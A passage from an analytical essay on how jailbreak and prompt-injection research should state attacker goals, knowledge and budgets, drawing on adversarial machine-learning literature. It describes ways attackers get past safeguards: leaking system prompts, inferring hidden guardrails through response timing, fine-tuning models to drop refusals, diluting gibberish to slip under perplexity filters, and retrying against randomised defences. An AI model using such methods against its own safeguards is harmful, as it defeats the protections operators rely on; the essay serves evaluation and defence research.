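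This also hinders defenders, who can't search automatically for the worst case or prove that a model has a property nobody has formally defined. They fall back on training against known attacks, adding filters or randomly altering the input.

Evaluation comes last, so all of these problems affect it. Judges also make mistakes, and in the extreme case a defence would be guaranteed a perfect score if it used the same judge as its filter. Companies change their models without notice, so nobody can be sure of repeating an earlier test.

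Rando and colleagues see the same drift in research on unlearning. The term once meant removing the influence of one item from a trained model so that the result matched a model trained without it, and exact methods for this exist. Researchers now want a model to forget everything dangerous about biological weapons but keep its knowledge of biology, and no list of training items corresponds to that goal.

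Rando and colleagues also consider the reply that these are the real problems. Tiny changes to pixels were always a stand-in for what attackers might do, and on this view researchers have finally stopped studying the stand-in. Another reply is that several layers of imperfect defences may make failures rare enough. They accept that layers protect users, but object that complicated and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. They propose separating two kinds of paper. A paper that warns of a real danger can use a loose idea of harm if the danger is clear and immediate, while one that aims at scientific understanding should choose a small, formal problem.

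The argument that vague goals cause trouble is persuasive, but it rests on examples, and research with clear goals has also had little success. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to small changes in pixels, a clearly defined goal, remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. The clear definition did let researchers show repeatedly that defences had failed, and jailbreak research would gain at least that much from clearer goals.

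### Narrower goals that somebody can check

The narrowest possible goal is an exact output, which few real attackers need. ARCA, the method by Jones and colleagues, can search for a prompt that makes a model produce a particular string, and a program can check the result by comparing the model's output with that string. This is a specific error in the sense of *Wild Patterns*.

The attacker's goal can be easier to state when it is an action. Rando and colleagues observe that the goal is often clear in prompt injection. For example, the attacker wants the model to send an email it shouldn't send, and a tester can check whether it did. Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) built a test environment on this principle. Rando and colleagues still list the definition of success among the difficulties of prompt injection, partly because a fair test needs a realistic simulation of the agent's surroundings,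 which takes a lot of work to build. As more models act as agents, more of the harms people worry about should be actions that a tester can check.

One way to specify what harmful text the attacker wants is to use a fixed list of requests. Wu and colleagues tested models on 510 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and sorted the behaviours by function and subject. The outputs still need a judge, but a fixed list prevents anyone from changing the requests after an attack fails.

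Another option is to raise the standard for success. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) divides responses into five categories and counts only detailed guidance that somebody could act on as a full success. Off-topic answers and superficial fragments count as failures. The categories also separate attacks that fail for different reasons. PAIR, a well-known automatic attack, mainly drew refusals, while another, ReNeLLM, mainly drew responses classed as "unhelpful".

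Together, these ideas let a developer make a claim that meets the standard in the guidelines. The developer could state that a filter prevents a given model from providing usable instructions for any request on a published list, name the judge, and define "usable" in writing. A single response containing such instructions would refute the claim, but an output that was merely embarrassing, such as a rude joke, would not.

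Such a claim would still not cover an attacker who splits a dangerous request into innocent-looking questions, since each answer could pass the test. To cover that case, the developer would have to define the attacker's goal over one or more whole conversations, and the judge would have to read them in full.

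## Stating what the attacker knows

An attacker who downloads a language model and can read every parameter has white-box access, while one who types into a chatbot and sees only its replies has black-box access. Jailbreak surveys use these two terms more than any other part of the older threat models, but they differ on what the terms describe. Most also do not specify whether the attacker knows about the defence, which matters most when someone claims that a defence works.

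### Four parts of knowledge

Biggio and Roli divide the attacker's possible knowledge into four parts:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data.
- $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of features, the properties of an input that the model uses, such as the words in an email.
- $f$ is the learning algorithm, together with the quantity that it minimizes during training.
- $w$ is the set of parameters that training produced.

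"Wild Patterns" writes the attacker's knowledge as $\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathcal{X}$ is the feature set, $f$ is the learning algorithm, and $w$ is its parameters and hyperparameters. A hat marks any part that the attacker knows only roughly.

| Level of knowledge | Notation | The attacker's position |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect (white-box) | $(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$ | Knows everything |
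| Limited, with surrogate data (grey-box) | $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, f, \hat{w})$ | Knows the features and the kind of algorithm, collects similar data and trains a surrogate |
| Limited, with surrogate learners (grey-box) | $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$ | Knows the features but must also guess the algorithm |
| Zero (black-box) | $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \hat{\mathcal{X}}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$ | Has a general idea of the system and can query it |

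A test that assumes the attacker has perfect knowledge estimates the most damage an attack could do. The level with surrogate learners also covers an attacker who knows the algorithm but finds it too hard to attack directly, and so prepares the attack on an easier model.

The last row has hats rather than blanks because, as Biggio and Roli argue, an attacker with no knowledge at all could not attack anything. Anyone who uses a classifier knows what it is for, and so knows roughly what data it learned from. For example, a network that tells animals apart must have learned from pictures of animals. The attacker also needs some idea of the features. Some malware detectors run a program and monitor its behavior. Adding code that never runs will not change such a detector's output, so the attacker will learn nothing from doing so.

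Similarly, a chatbot's users know roughly what kind of text it learned from, and they can guess most of the subjects its developers trained it to refuse.

Attackers can also have partial knowledge of language models in ways that were less common with classifiers. Shayegani and colleagues mention an attacker who knows a model's parameters from before fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use. This happens when a company fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result private. The attacker then has a good estimate $\hat{w}$ without training a surrogate. However, the four parts do not cover the hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot, or a guardrail around it.

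### The same words with different boundaries

The three classical texts already differed in their terms for what the attacker knows. Papernot and colleagues, in their SoK, call an attack white-box if the attacker has *some* information about the model or its training data. Carlini and colleagues, in their guidelines, use the term for complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. An attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters is therefore white-box in the SoK, grey-box in *Wild Patterns*, and neither in the guidelines.

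Papernot and colleagues are not fully consistent either. They first list knowledge of the training data as a form of white-box access, but their chart of published attacks has a black-box row for attackers who can see the training data. The chart is still more informative than the two labels because it also records whether the attacker can see the model's outputs, and whether the attacker can feed inputs to the model directly or only through a camera or other equipment.

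### Secrets that a defence may keep

Carlini and colleagues argue that the designer of a defence should assume that the attacker knows exactly how it works, even if the attacker has only black-box access to the model. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that dates from 1883. The opposite approach, relying on nobody finding out how the defence works, is called "security through obscurity".

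The principle does allow some secrets. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and hide only the keys. Carlini and colleagues say that a defence may also hide a small amount of information if it passes two tests:

1. The defender can replace the secret easily. If it leaks, there must be an efficient way to generate a new one.
2. An attacker who queries the system cannot extract any information about the secret.

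Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input are acceptable, provided that the attacker is assumed to know how the system draws them. A fixed random vector $r$ that the system adds to every output is not. If the attacker sees $g(x) = f(x) + r$ and can predict $f(x)$, one subtraction reveals the secret:

$$r = g(x) - f(x)$$

Carlini and colleagues' tests apply to chatbots, although they did not have chatbots in mind. One common secret is the system prompt, text that the developer places before the user's first message to tell the model how to behave. According to Peláez-González and colleagues, companies hide it because changing it is one way to jailbreak a model. But hiding the prompt doesn't stop anyone from changing it. Companies prevent changes by controlling who can write to that part of the input, which would work just as well if the prompt were public.

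The system prompt does badly on both tests for a secret. The developer can reword it in minutes, but the new version has to give much the same instructions, so an attacker who has read the old one still knows most of what matters. An attacker can also use queries to get the model to disclose its prompt, which Dong and colleagues describe as "prompt leaking". They report that 31 of 36 real applications were vulnerable to HOUYI, a prompt injection attack whose uses include prompt leaking, though that figure covers prompt injection in general and not necessarily leaks. Anyone testing a chatbot should therefore assume that the attacker has read the system prompt.

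Yi and colleagues describe a secret that is more like a cryptographic key. The developer puts a string of random text in the system prompt and trains the model to behave safely whenever the string is present, so that the model stays safe even if a customer later retrains it on harmful examples. A new string is easy to generate, but the model has to be trained again to learn it. The string must also never leak, even though it is in the system prompt.

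An undisclosed guardrail is a harder case. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, its security should not depend on keeping the design secret, which leaves only the parameters as the secret. A company cannot replace those quickly, because it would have to retrain the guardrail or buy another. An attacker could also train a surrogate by sending queries and using each blocked or answered request as an example. The company can make this harder by making blocked responses look like the model's own refusals. This may happen in the set-up that Wang and colleagues describe, where a standard apology replaces a blocked response. But replies can reveal information in other ways. Yi and colleagues report that Deng and colleagues were inspired by a database attack that relies on response times, and used what they learned about the hidden defences of Bing Chat and Bard to get past them.

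Some defences for language models pass both tests. SmoothLLM, which Yi and colleagues also describe, makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes characters in each. An attacker may know the whole procedure but cannot know which characters will change next time. Keeping that random choice secret is legitimate, though this doesn't show that the defence works.

A chatbot's parameters clearly fail the first test of a legitimate secret, because retraining a large model is slow and expensive. A single leak would permanently defeat any safety claim that depends on hiding them. Carlini and colleagues accept black-box threat models as a category, but they give advice only on white-box tests, because a defence that holds against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against one with less, but not vice versa.

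### How jailbreak surveys use the terms

Yi and colleagues sort attacks mainly by how transparent the target model is to the attacker, and they have no grey-box category. They divide white-box attacks into those that use gradients, those that use logits (the scores from which a model computes the probability of each possible next word), and those that retrain the model.

Gradient-based attacks need the parameters of some model, but not always the target's. Zou and colleagues prepared their attack on models they could inspect, and it also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Their attack on ChatGPT was therefore a transfer attack made with limited knowledge of the target. The survey uses its label to describe the technique, whereas *Wild Patterns* uses it to describe what an attacker knows about a particular target.

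The attacks that use output probabilities fit the white-box label less well. Yi and colleagues introduce them as attacks for people who lack full white-box information. Carlini and colleagues say that a black-box attacker may see predicted probabilities, and Biggio and Roli say the same of confidence scores. Yi and colleagues are also inconsistent, because they class AutoDAN-HGA, an attack by Liu and colleagues, as black-box although it ranks candidate prompts by the probability of the response. Dong and colleagues class it as white-box.

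Some of the other attacks in this group require the capability to control how the model picks its words, which an attacker usually has only when running the model on their own computer.

An attacker can retrain a model without seeing its parameters. Papernot and colleagues separate attackers who can look inside a finished model from those who can change it, and they treat tampering with the training data or the learning algorithm as an attack on training. Zhan and colleagues retrained GPT-4, whose parameters are secret, on 340 examples and then got harmful responses with a 95% success rate. Yi and colleagues list this study under white-box attacks, and Dong and colleagues list it under grey-box. Neither label indicates that the danger came from letting customers retrain the model.

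Dong and colleagues list 41 attacks in their table, of which 7 are white-box, 22 black-box and 12 grey-box. They define grey-box as partial access, "typically to some training data", but the 12 grey-box attacks have little in common. Besides retraining, they include planting false texts in a database that the model draws on, which changes its input, and steering the model's internal signals as it runs, which normally requires white-box access. Dong and colleagues also write that a black-box attacker cannot observe the model's outputs. This must be a mistake, because in several of their black-box attacks the attacker uses the model's replies to improve a prompt.

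| Survey | What "white-box" and "black-box" describe | Treatment of partial access |
|---|---|---|
| Shayegani and colleagues | The attacker's access to the model | "Mixed/grey box", such as a known architecture with unknown parameters |
| Dong and colleagues | The attacker's access to the model | Grey-box, covering retraining, poisoned databases and backdoors |
| Yi and colleagues | How transparent the model is to the attacker | No category; output probabilities and retraining count as white-box |
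| Peláez-González and colleagues | The access that an attack needs, as a secondary label | No separate label |
| Wang and colleagues | The guardrail's access to the model it protects | Does not apply |

In the last row, Wang and colleagues call a guardrail black-box if it can protect a model without access to the model's internals. This label is useful to someone buying a guardrail for a closed model, but it doesn't describe what the attacker knows.

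A company that offers a chatbot over the internet might skip a survey's white-box chapter because nobody outside can see the model's parameters. In the survey by Yi and colleagues, it would then miss attacks that use a retraining service or published probabilities. Asking what the attacker can see and what the attacker can change would help such a company more than the labels do.

### Knowing the model and knowing the defence

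An attacker may know a great deal about the defence and very little about the model. Meta has published Llama Guard, a guardrail whose parameters anyone can download. If a company puts it in front of a closed model, an attacker can study the guardrail in full but can only send queries to the model. The opposite happens when a company puts a private filter in front of a public model. To describe both cases, a threat model needs two entries:

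$$\theta = (\theta_{\text{model}}, \; \theta_{\text{defence}})$$

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the second entry is always full knowledge, apart from legitimate secrets, whatever the first is. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They call this attacker "zero-knowledge", a term that *Wild Patterns* uses instead for an attacker who knows little about the model. Carlini had used an unaware attacker in earlier work with David Wagner, but only to show that some defences failed even against this weak opponent. According to the guidelines, Carlini and Wagner regret not making that purpose explicit. The guidelines also include a request that others stop citing the work to justify assuming an unaware attacker.

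Among the surveys, Dong and colleagues come closest to separating the two kinds of knowledge. They consider an attacker who knows that the guardrail is Llama Guard and has full access to it, and they point out that this attacker could search for prompts that defeat the model and the guardrail together. But their table has only one column for access. It marks six of the 41 attacks as claimed to defeat guardrails, without recording what the attackers knew about those guardrails.

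Wang and colleagues treat the model and the guardrail as two separate obstacles that a jailbreak has to get past. But the six dimensions by which they classify guardrails don't include the attacker's knowledge of the guardrail, so two guardrails could have the same entry even if only one had faced informed attackers.

Yi et al. and Shayegani et al. define an attacker's access only in relation to the model. Yi et al. describe PRP, an attack on systems in which a second model filters the first one's output, but group it with the gradient-based attacks on models. A reader who wants to know whether a defence was tested against an informed attacker has to check in the original paper how its authors chose their attacks.

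### Do real attackers compute gradients?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) criticizes the assumption that attackers know everything, arguing that researchers have concentrated on powerful attacks while real attackers get by with simple tactics. The team included people from Meta and the security company Norton. The idea came from a July 2022 seminar where industry participants kept saying that "real attackers guess".

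Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company's working detector of phishing sites, fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The team looked closely at a small number of the rest and found decades-old tricks.

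Real systems also consist of more than a single model. Facebook's spam detection, another of their cases, has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. A spammer has to get past all of them and receives no immediate feedback. Attackers can see only part of such a system, which makes it hard to train surrogates. Yet of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that the team found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 78 considered only deep learning.

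They conclude from this that threat models should cover the whole system and account for what an attack costs. They also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

The phishing evidence consists of pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it would not include a page that fooled the detector completely. Incident databases similarly leave out attacks that nobody noticed. In their presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer cautiously, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

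Later work supports part of their case. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* and found that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do in practice, although all six kinds of attack in the study were relevant to real systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting intruders in computer networks, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection.

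Users wrote early jailbreaks by hand, with no access to the model's internals. But some attackers now have full knowledge of the model, because anyone can download an open one. Even then, they may retrain the model rather than use gradients to search for a jailbreak prompt. Yi and colleagues report that Lermen and colleagues retrained two open models, Llama 2 and Mixtral, at little cost and brought their refusal rate on jailbreak prompts below 1%.

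Carlini and colleagues give a reason to test with gradients that doesn't depend on how real attackers behave. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random tries. A tester who makes a million random tries has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, while an attack that searches for the failure may find it quickly. The search measures how bad the worst case is, whatever might cause it.

The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Carlini and colleagues accept that a team protecting one spam filter from outsiders needs a different test from a team measuring the worst-case behaviour of a self-driving car. A company may reasonably claim that its chatbot resists people who can only send it messages, if it states that limit. The two positions still differ on whether the company may also count on those people not knowing its defences. Apruzzese and colleagues are right that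 this ignorance protects real systems, and a company deciding where to spend money should take it into account. But it is a much weaker basis for a published claim, because one leak or one former employee can end it, and outsiders cannot check how much of the protection depended on it.

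## Stating what the attacker may change and how much effort is allowed

An attacker who may change an entire image can always change a classifier's answer, for example by replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Tests of image classifiers therefore limit how far the attacker may alter an input. Such a limit makes little sense for prompts, because a chatbot's user may type anything. Jailbreak tests need other limits, such as a maximum number of attempts, but some surveys define the problem without any limit.

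### Budgets and distances

Biggio and Roli treat the attacker's capability as a set of permitted changes, which depends on the application. Someone who disguises malware, for example, may add code that never runs but must not break the program. For a single input $x$, their general formula for the best attack becomes

$$x^\star \in \arg\max_{x' \in \Phi(x)} \mathcal{A}(x', \theta)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may use, $\theta$ is what the attacker knows, and $\mathcal{A}$ measures how well an altered input serves the attacker's goal. For pictures, two constraints define the set:

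$$d(x, x') \le d_{\max}, \qquad x_{\text{lb}} \preceq x' \preceq x_{\text{ub}}$$

The first is the distance limit from the detergent example. The second sets a minimum and maximum value for each pixel. This keeps the picture valid and can also protect part of it, because a pixel cannot change if both limits equal its original value.

Researchers usually measure the distance with one of four norms. Suppose an attacker changes one pixel by 3 and another by 4.

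- The $\ell_0$ norm counts the changed pixels, so the distance is 2.
- The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of the changes, which gives 7.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of $3^2 + 4^2$, which is 5.
- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, which is 4.

The choice of norm affects how the altered image looks. Under an $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attacker tends to change every pixel slightly, which resembles a faint blur. An $\ell_1$ limit favours large changes to a few pixels, which look like salt-and-pepper noise.

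Carlini and colleagues give two common ways to turn a distance into a measure of robustness. One fixes the budget $\epsilon$ and finds the worst loss that an attacker can cause within it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' : \, d(x,x') < \epsilon} L\big(f(x'), y\big) \Big]$$

The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer $f(x')$ gets further from the right answer $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. The other measure fixes the outcome and finds the smallest change that achieves it:

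$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \min_{x' : \, f(x') \neq y} d(x, x') \Big]$$

Researchers usually can't compute either one exactly for a large model, so they run an attack and report the result. A weak attack therefore makes the model look more robust than it is.

### A spam filter under a growing budget

A toy spam filter starts every message at a score of −1, then adds 2 for the word "free", adds 1.5 for "prize" and subtracts 1.5 for "meeting". It marks any message that scores above zero as spam. A message containing "free" and "prize" scores −1 + 2 + 1.5 = 2.5.

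The spammer may misspell a bad word, so that the filter no longer recognises it, or add the good word "meeting". Each edit counts as one change, so the limit on edits is an $\ell_0$ budget. The best single change, misspelling "free", leaves a score of 0.5, and the filter still catches the message. With two changes, the spammer can either misspell both bad words or misspell "free" and add "meeting". Both options give a score of −1, which passes.

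A second message, which contains only "free", starts at 1 and passes after a single change.

| Changes allowed | Lowest score, "free" and "prize" | Lowest score, "free" only | Share of the spam caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 50% |
| 2 | −1 | −2.5 | 0% |

Plotting the last column against the first gives a security evaluation curve, which shows how quickly protection fails as the attacker gets more freedom. A test at one budget cannot show this. Biggio and Roli sketch the curves of two hypothetical classifiers. One is more accurate when nobody attacks it but loses accuracy faster as the budget grows, so a designer who expects attacks might choose the other.

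Carlini and colleagues recommend the same kind of plot, with the horizontal axis extended until the attack succeeds every time, because an attacker with no limit can always swap the input for a real example of another class. If the curve levels off before that, someone has probably applied the attack incorrectly. When pixels run from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any picture into plain grey, so a claim that a classifier does better than guessing at that budget cannot be true.

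### Why the smallest change is a poor test of security

An attacker who is allowed a certain amount of change will normally use all of it to push the classifier as far as possible towards the wrong answer, because there is no reason to stop when the classifier is only just wrong. For Biggio and Roli, the main misconception about evasion attacks is the belief, mentioned earlier, that an adversarial example must be the smallest change that works.

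In the spam filter example, a spammer allowed two changes could misspell "prize" and add "meeting", for a score of −0.5, or misspell both bad words, for −1. Both messages pass. But suppose the spammer calculated these scores on a surrogate, and the real filter starts messages at −0.3 instead of −1. The first message now scores 0.2 and the filter catches it, while the second scores −0.3 and still passes. For the same reason, attacks that fool a surrogate by a wide margin transfer better to other models. Carlini and Wagner used high-confidence attacks to break several defences proposed against minimal changes.

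There is also an objection to the average. In the spam example the average smallest change is 1.5 edits, a figure that hides the fact that half the spam gets through after one. A curve supports a more useful statement: if the change stays below $\epsilon$, accuracy falls by no more than $\delta$. (That holds only if no better attack exists.)

This second objection applies to the average, not to minimal changes themselves. Carlini and colleagues point out that a tester who knows the smallest successful change for each input can sort the inputs by that distance and read off the whole curve. This method often takes the least computation, because other attacks need a fresh run for each budget. The point about margins is stronger, especially where the attacker doesn't know the model exactly.

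### The robot's curve

The robot vision example in *Wild Patterns* comes from an experiment in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (2017), by Melis, Demontis, Biggio, Roli and colleagues. The iCub robot learns new objects from a human teacher, and retraining a deep network each time would take too much computing power. Instead, a fixed network turns each picture into 4,096 numbers, and a simpler classifier, which the robot can update quickly, names the object from those numbers.

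Melis and colleagues tested three versions of the simpler classifier under growing $\ell_2$ budgets. Two standard versions lost accuracy at about the same rate. The third used the earlier defence of rejecting inputs too unlike the training data, and its accuracy declined more slowly in most tests. A stricter threshold improved security further but made the robot reject more ordinary pictures. At larger budgets, the altered pictures produced numbers that looked just like those of the wrong object, so no classifier using those numbers could have told them apart. According to Biggio and Roli, the changes became barely visible at a distance of about 150 to 200 for pictures of 128 by 128 pixels with three colour channels.

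The curve shows a suspicious rise in accuracy at small budgets for the version with rejection. Melis and colleagues suggest that the first small changes moved the pictures into empty regions, where the classifier rejected them. But an attacker with a larger budget can always choose to change less, or nothing, so accuracy should never rise with the budget. Carlini and colleagues later listed this pattern as a sign of a faulty attack, so the defence was probably somewhat weaker than the curve indicates.

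Another measurement shows that distance alone is a poor guide to a change's effect. The team altered pictures by an $\ell_2$ distance of 10, first at random and then in the direction an attacker would choose. The random changes moved the network's 4,096 numbers by an average distance of 0.022, and the chosen changes moved them by 2.386, more than a hundred times as far.

The limits on individual pixels also let the team simulate a sticker that somebody could attach to a real detergent bottle, by allowing changes only to the label. The changes became easier to notice, but the attack still worked in simulation, though the team did not make the sticker.

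### What a distance limit leaves out

Carlini and colleagues describe limits based on norms as "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats. They ask anyone who uses such a limit to justify it, and note that a suitable distance and budget depend on the task. People can often still read a small picture of a handwritten digit after every pixel has changed by up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, but changes of 0.2 make most small colour photographs unrecognisable. They still defend using these limits because they are precise enough to test, and a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Passing the test doesn't show that the model is safe in use.

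Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, go further. They examined the rules in well over fifty papers on defences. In nearly all of them, the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may alter it only within a small norm. They then looked for real attackers who face such rules, and sorted the possibilities by what the attacker may submit:

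- **An indistinguishable change.** A person must be unable to tell the altered input from the original. They found no convincing real case in which an attacker needed this.
- **A change that preserves the content.** A pirate who streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright detector, but viewers will put up with a cropped picture.
- **A non-suspicious input.** People banned from a building may wear any disguise that the guards take for a real face.
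- **An input with required content.** A spammer may write any message that delivers the advertisement.
- **An unconstrained input.** A thief may show anything at all to the face recognition system of a stolen phone.

Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most pictures it is a large change in every norm. Raising the budget enough to allow the shift would also allow pictures that look completely different.

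Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the strongest defence then known for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3. When they changed only the background and left the digit readable, the model got every picture wrong. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also worked well. The attacker needed no knowledge of the model, and half the attacks took six tries or fewer. These results didn't disprove the defence's stated claim, but they showed that the claim would mean little to a company that filters forbidden images.

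They also considered the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model will misclassify an ordinary input. Many defences make this attack more likely to succeed because they increase the model's errors on ordinary pictures. Real attackers may not attack the model at all. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and works in any light.

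Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this. He argued that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them. He also argued that designers should weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness by estimating how often attackers will be present. In one comparison he had worked on, a particular defence justified the loss of ordinary accuracy only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs.

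Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2019 guidelines, which cite the paper by Gilmer and colleagues. The two texts agree more than their tones suggest. Both accept small norms as a scientific exercise but reject them as evidence that a product is secure. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some older research from their criticism, including work on spam that limited the number of changed words. That limit was practical because a message with too many changes becomes unreadable, and the toy filter's budget is realistic for the same reason.

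### Prompts without a starting point

The user who asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions belongs in the same group as the phone thief, because nobody else has to read the prompt and it need not resemble any earlier one. The dishonest seller who hides instructions on a product page is more like the people in disguise, since shoppers must not notice the text.

For images, limiting the norm of the change was a proxy for preserving what the picture showed, such as a cat. Rando and colleagues see no natural limit on a jailbreak prompt because it has no original meaning to preserve. Researchers have used invented roles, persuasion, strings of gibberish and very long inputs, and no single distance measure applies to all of them.

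In their survey, Wang and colleagues define the attacker as choosing a prompt from $\mathcal{T}^*$, the set of all strings of any length that the model's vocabulary can form. Peláez-González and colleagues likewise write that users can enter any string, limited only by the vocabulary.

Their account does include a useful limit on where the attacker may write, even if a threat model for a chatbot can't sensibly limit what the attacker writes. A chatbot's full input has three regions: the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier words. Users of a commercial service control only their messages, so they cannot write the opening of the model's answer. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can write in all three regions.

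Some attackers can also alter the model. In older research on image classifiers, letting the attacker retrain the model would have made the test pointless, because anyone could train a model to be inaccurate. An attacker who wants harmful text from a language model doesn't mind damaging its other abilities, so Rando and colleagues list retraining and pruning (removing parts of the network) among the attacks that researchers now allow. Researchers evaluating a defence should specify whether they cover these attacks.

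Researchers could still set artificial limits. Rando and colleagues suggest fixed-length prefixes or a cap on the number of changes to a sentence, and observe that the field has largely avoided both. Either limit would allow a fair comparison between two defences and a proper security evaluation curve, but it would not justify telling customers that a chatbot is safe, for the reasons Gilmer and colleagues gave in 2018.

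### Perplexity as a limit on the text

The nearest thing to a distance in the jailbreak surveys is perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. Yi and colleagues describe it as one of two general metrics for jailbreak research, alongside the attack success rate. For a text of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the formula is

$$\text{PPL}(W) = \exp\!\Big( -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \Pr(w_i \mid w_{<i}) \Big)$$

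where $\Pr(w_i \mid w_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading those before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Gibberish whose tokens each had a probability of one in a thousand would have a perplexity of 1,000.

Some defences block prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold. That threshold sets the attacker's budget, since any text that stays under it is allowed. But perplexity is averaged over the whole prompt, so ordinary text can hide a strange passage. Ten tokens of that gibberish after thirty tokens of the ordinary text would give the whole prompt a perplexity of only about 32. This may be why the defence by Jain and colleagues, which Yi and colleagues describe, checks segments of the prompt as well as the whole.

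A threshold on perplexity corresponds roughly to the "non-suspicious" group in the scheme of Gilmer and colleagues, with a language model in place of the guard. Perplexity does not measure distance from an original and is unrelated to harm. Wang and colleagues note that early filters of this type work only against attacks that add unreadable text. Jailbreaks that people write are usually fluent, and later automatic methods, such as AutoDAN, are designed to produce readable text.

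Perplexity figures are also hard to compare across papers. According to Yi and colleagues, papers on attacks usually compute perplexity with the model under attack, while papers on defences tend to use one strong model throughout. Different models give the same prompt different scores, so a perplexity limit means little unless readers know which model was used to compute it.

### Computation and queries

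Limiting the attacker's effort instead of the changes to the text conflicts with the older rules. Carlini and colleagues want testers to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will spend whatever time the best attack requires. They see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker could compute 100 steps of a gradient attack but not 1,000, and they expect testers to keep going until more steps stop helping. A limit on computation is therefore a weak basis for claiming that a model resists attacks run on the attacker's own machine. Computers get cheaper, and once someone publishes a prompt that took weeks to find, others can use it without repeating the search.

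Yet a defence can appear to hold because attacking it takes so much computation, as with the simple defences that Jain and colleagues studied. The evaluation should then state how much computation the testers used, so that readers can judge whether an attacker with more would have done better. The 2026 SoK on robustness against jailbreaks instead lists low effort among the attacker's goals, which describes a preference but gives testers no limit to apply.

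A limit on queries is easier to justify when the attacker has to use a company's service, because the company can count them. Carlini and colleagues accept a limited number of queries as one form of black-box access. They warn that black-box attacks on image classifiers may need more than 100,000 queries, so a test that stops after a few hundred may only show that the tester stopped too early. Attacks on chatbots can need far fewer, as in Chao and colleagues' 2023 paper on the automatic attack PAIR, "Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries".

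Yi and colleagues leave that number out of their description of PAIR, though they do mention effort for some other attacks. For example, they report that Yang and colleagues made models much easier to jailbreak by retraining them on 100 harmful examples, within an hour on one graphics processor. But neither of Yi and colleagues' two general metrics includes the attacker's queries, computation or attempts. The efficiency section of Wang and colleagues' evaluation framework covers the delay and memory use that a guardrail adds for the defender. The framework could also record the effort each attack takes, since it already times the defence.

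### Repeated attempts

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. The definition by Wang and colleagues is about the chance that a single response succeeds. An attacker who can try again needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

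$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. With 500 attempts, it is above 99%.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 5% |

Each row is a security evaluation curve with the number of attempts in place of distance. A developer who reports a 1% success rate from one attempt per request has measured only the first point on that curve. To keep a persistent attacker's chance of success at about 5% over 500 attempts, the success rate per attempt would have to be about one in 10,000, and a test with a few hundred prompts could not reliably detect a rate that low.

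The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is often untrue. A reported rate of 1% could mean that every harmful request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt. It could also mean that one request in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do, so repeating them achieves nothing. Most real results probably lie between these cases. Telling them apart requires repeating each request many times and publishing the results for each one.

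The number of attempts also matters for randomised defences. SmoothLLM, for example, chooses new characters to change at random on each attempt, so every retry gives the attacker another chance that the changes will miss whatever makes the jailbreak work. An evaluation that allows one attempt per prompt would not detect this.

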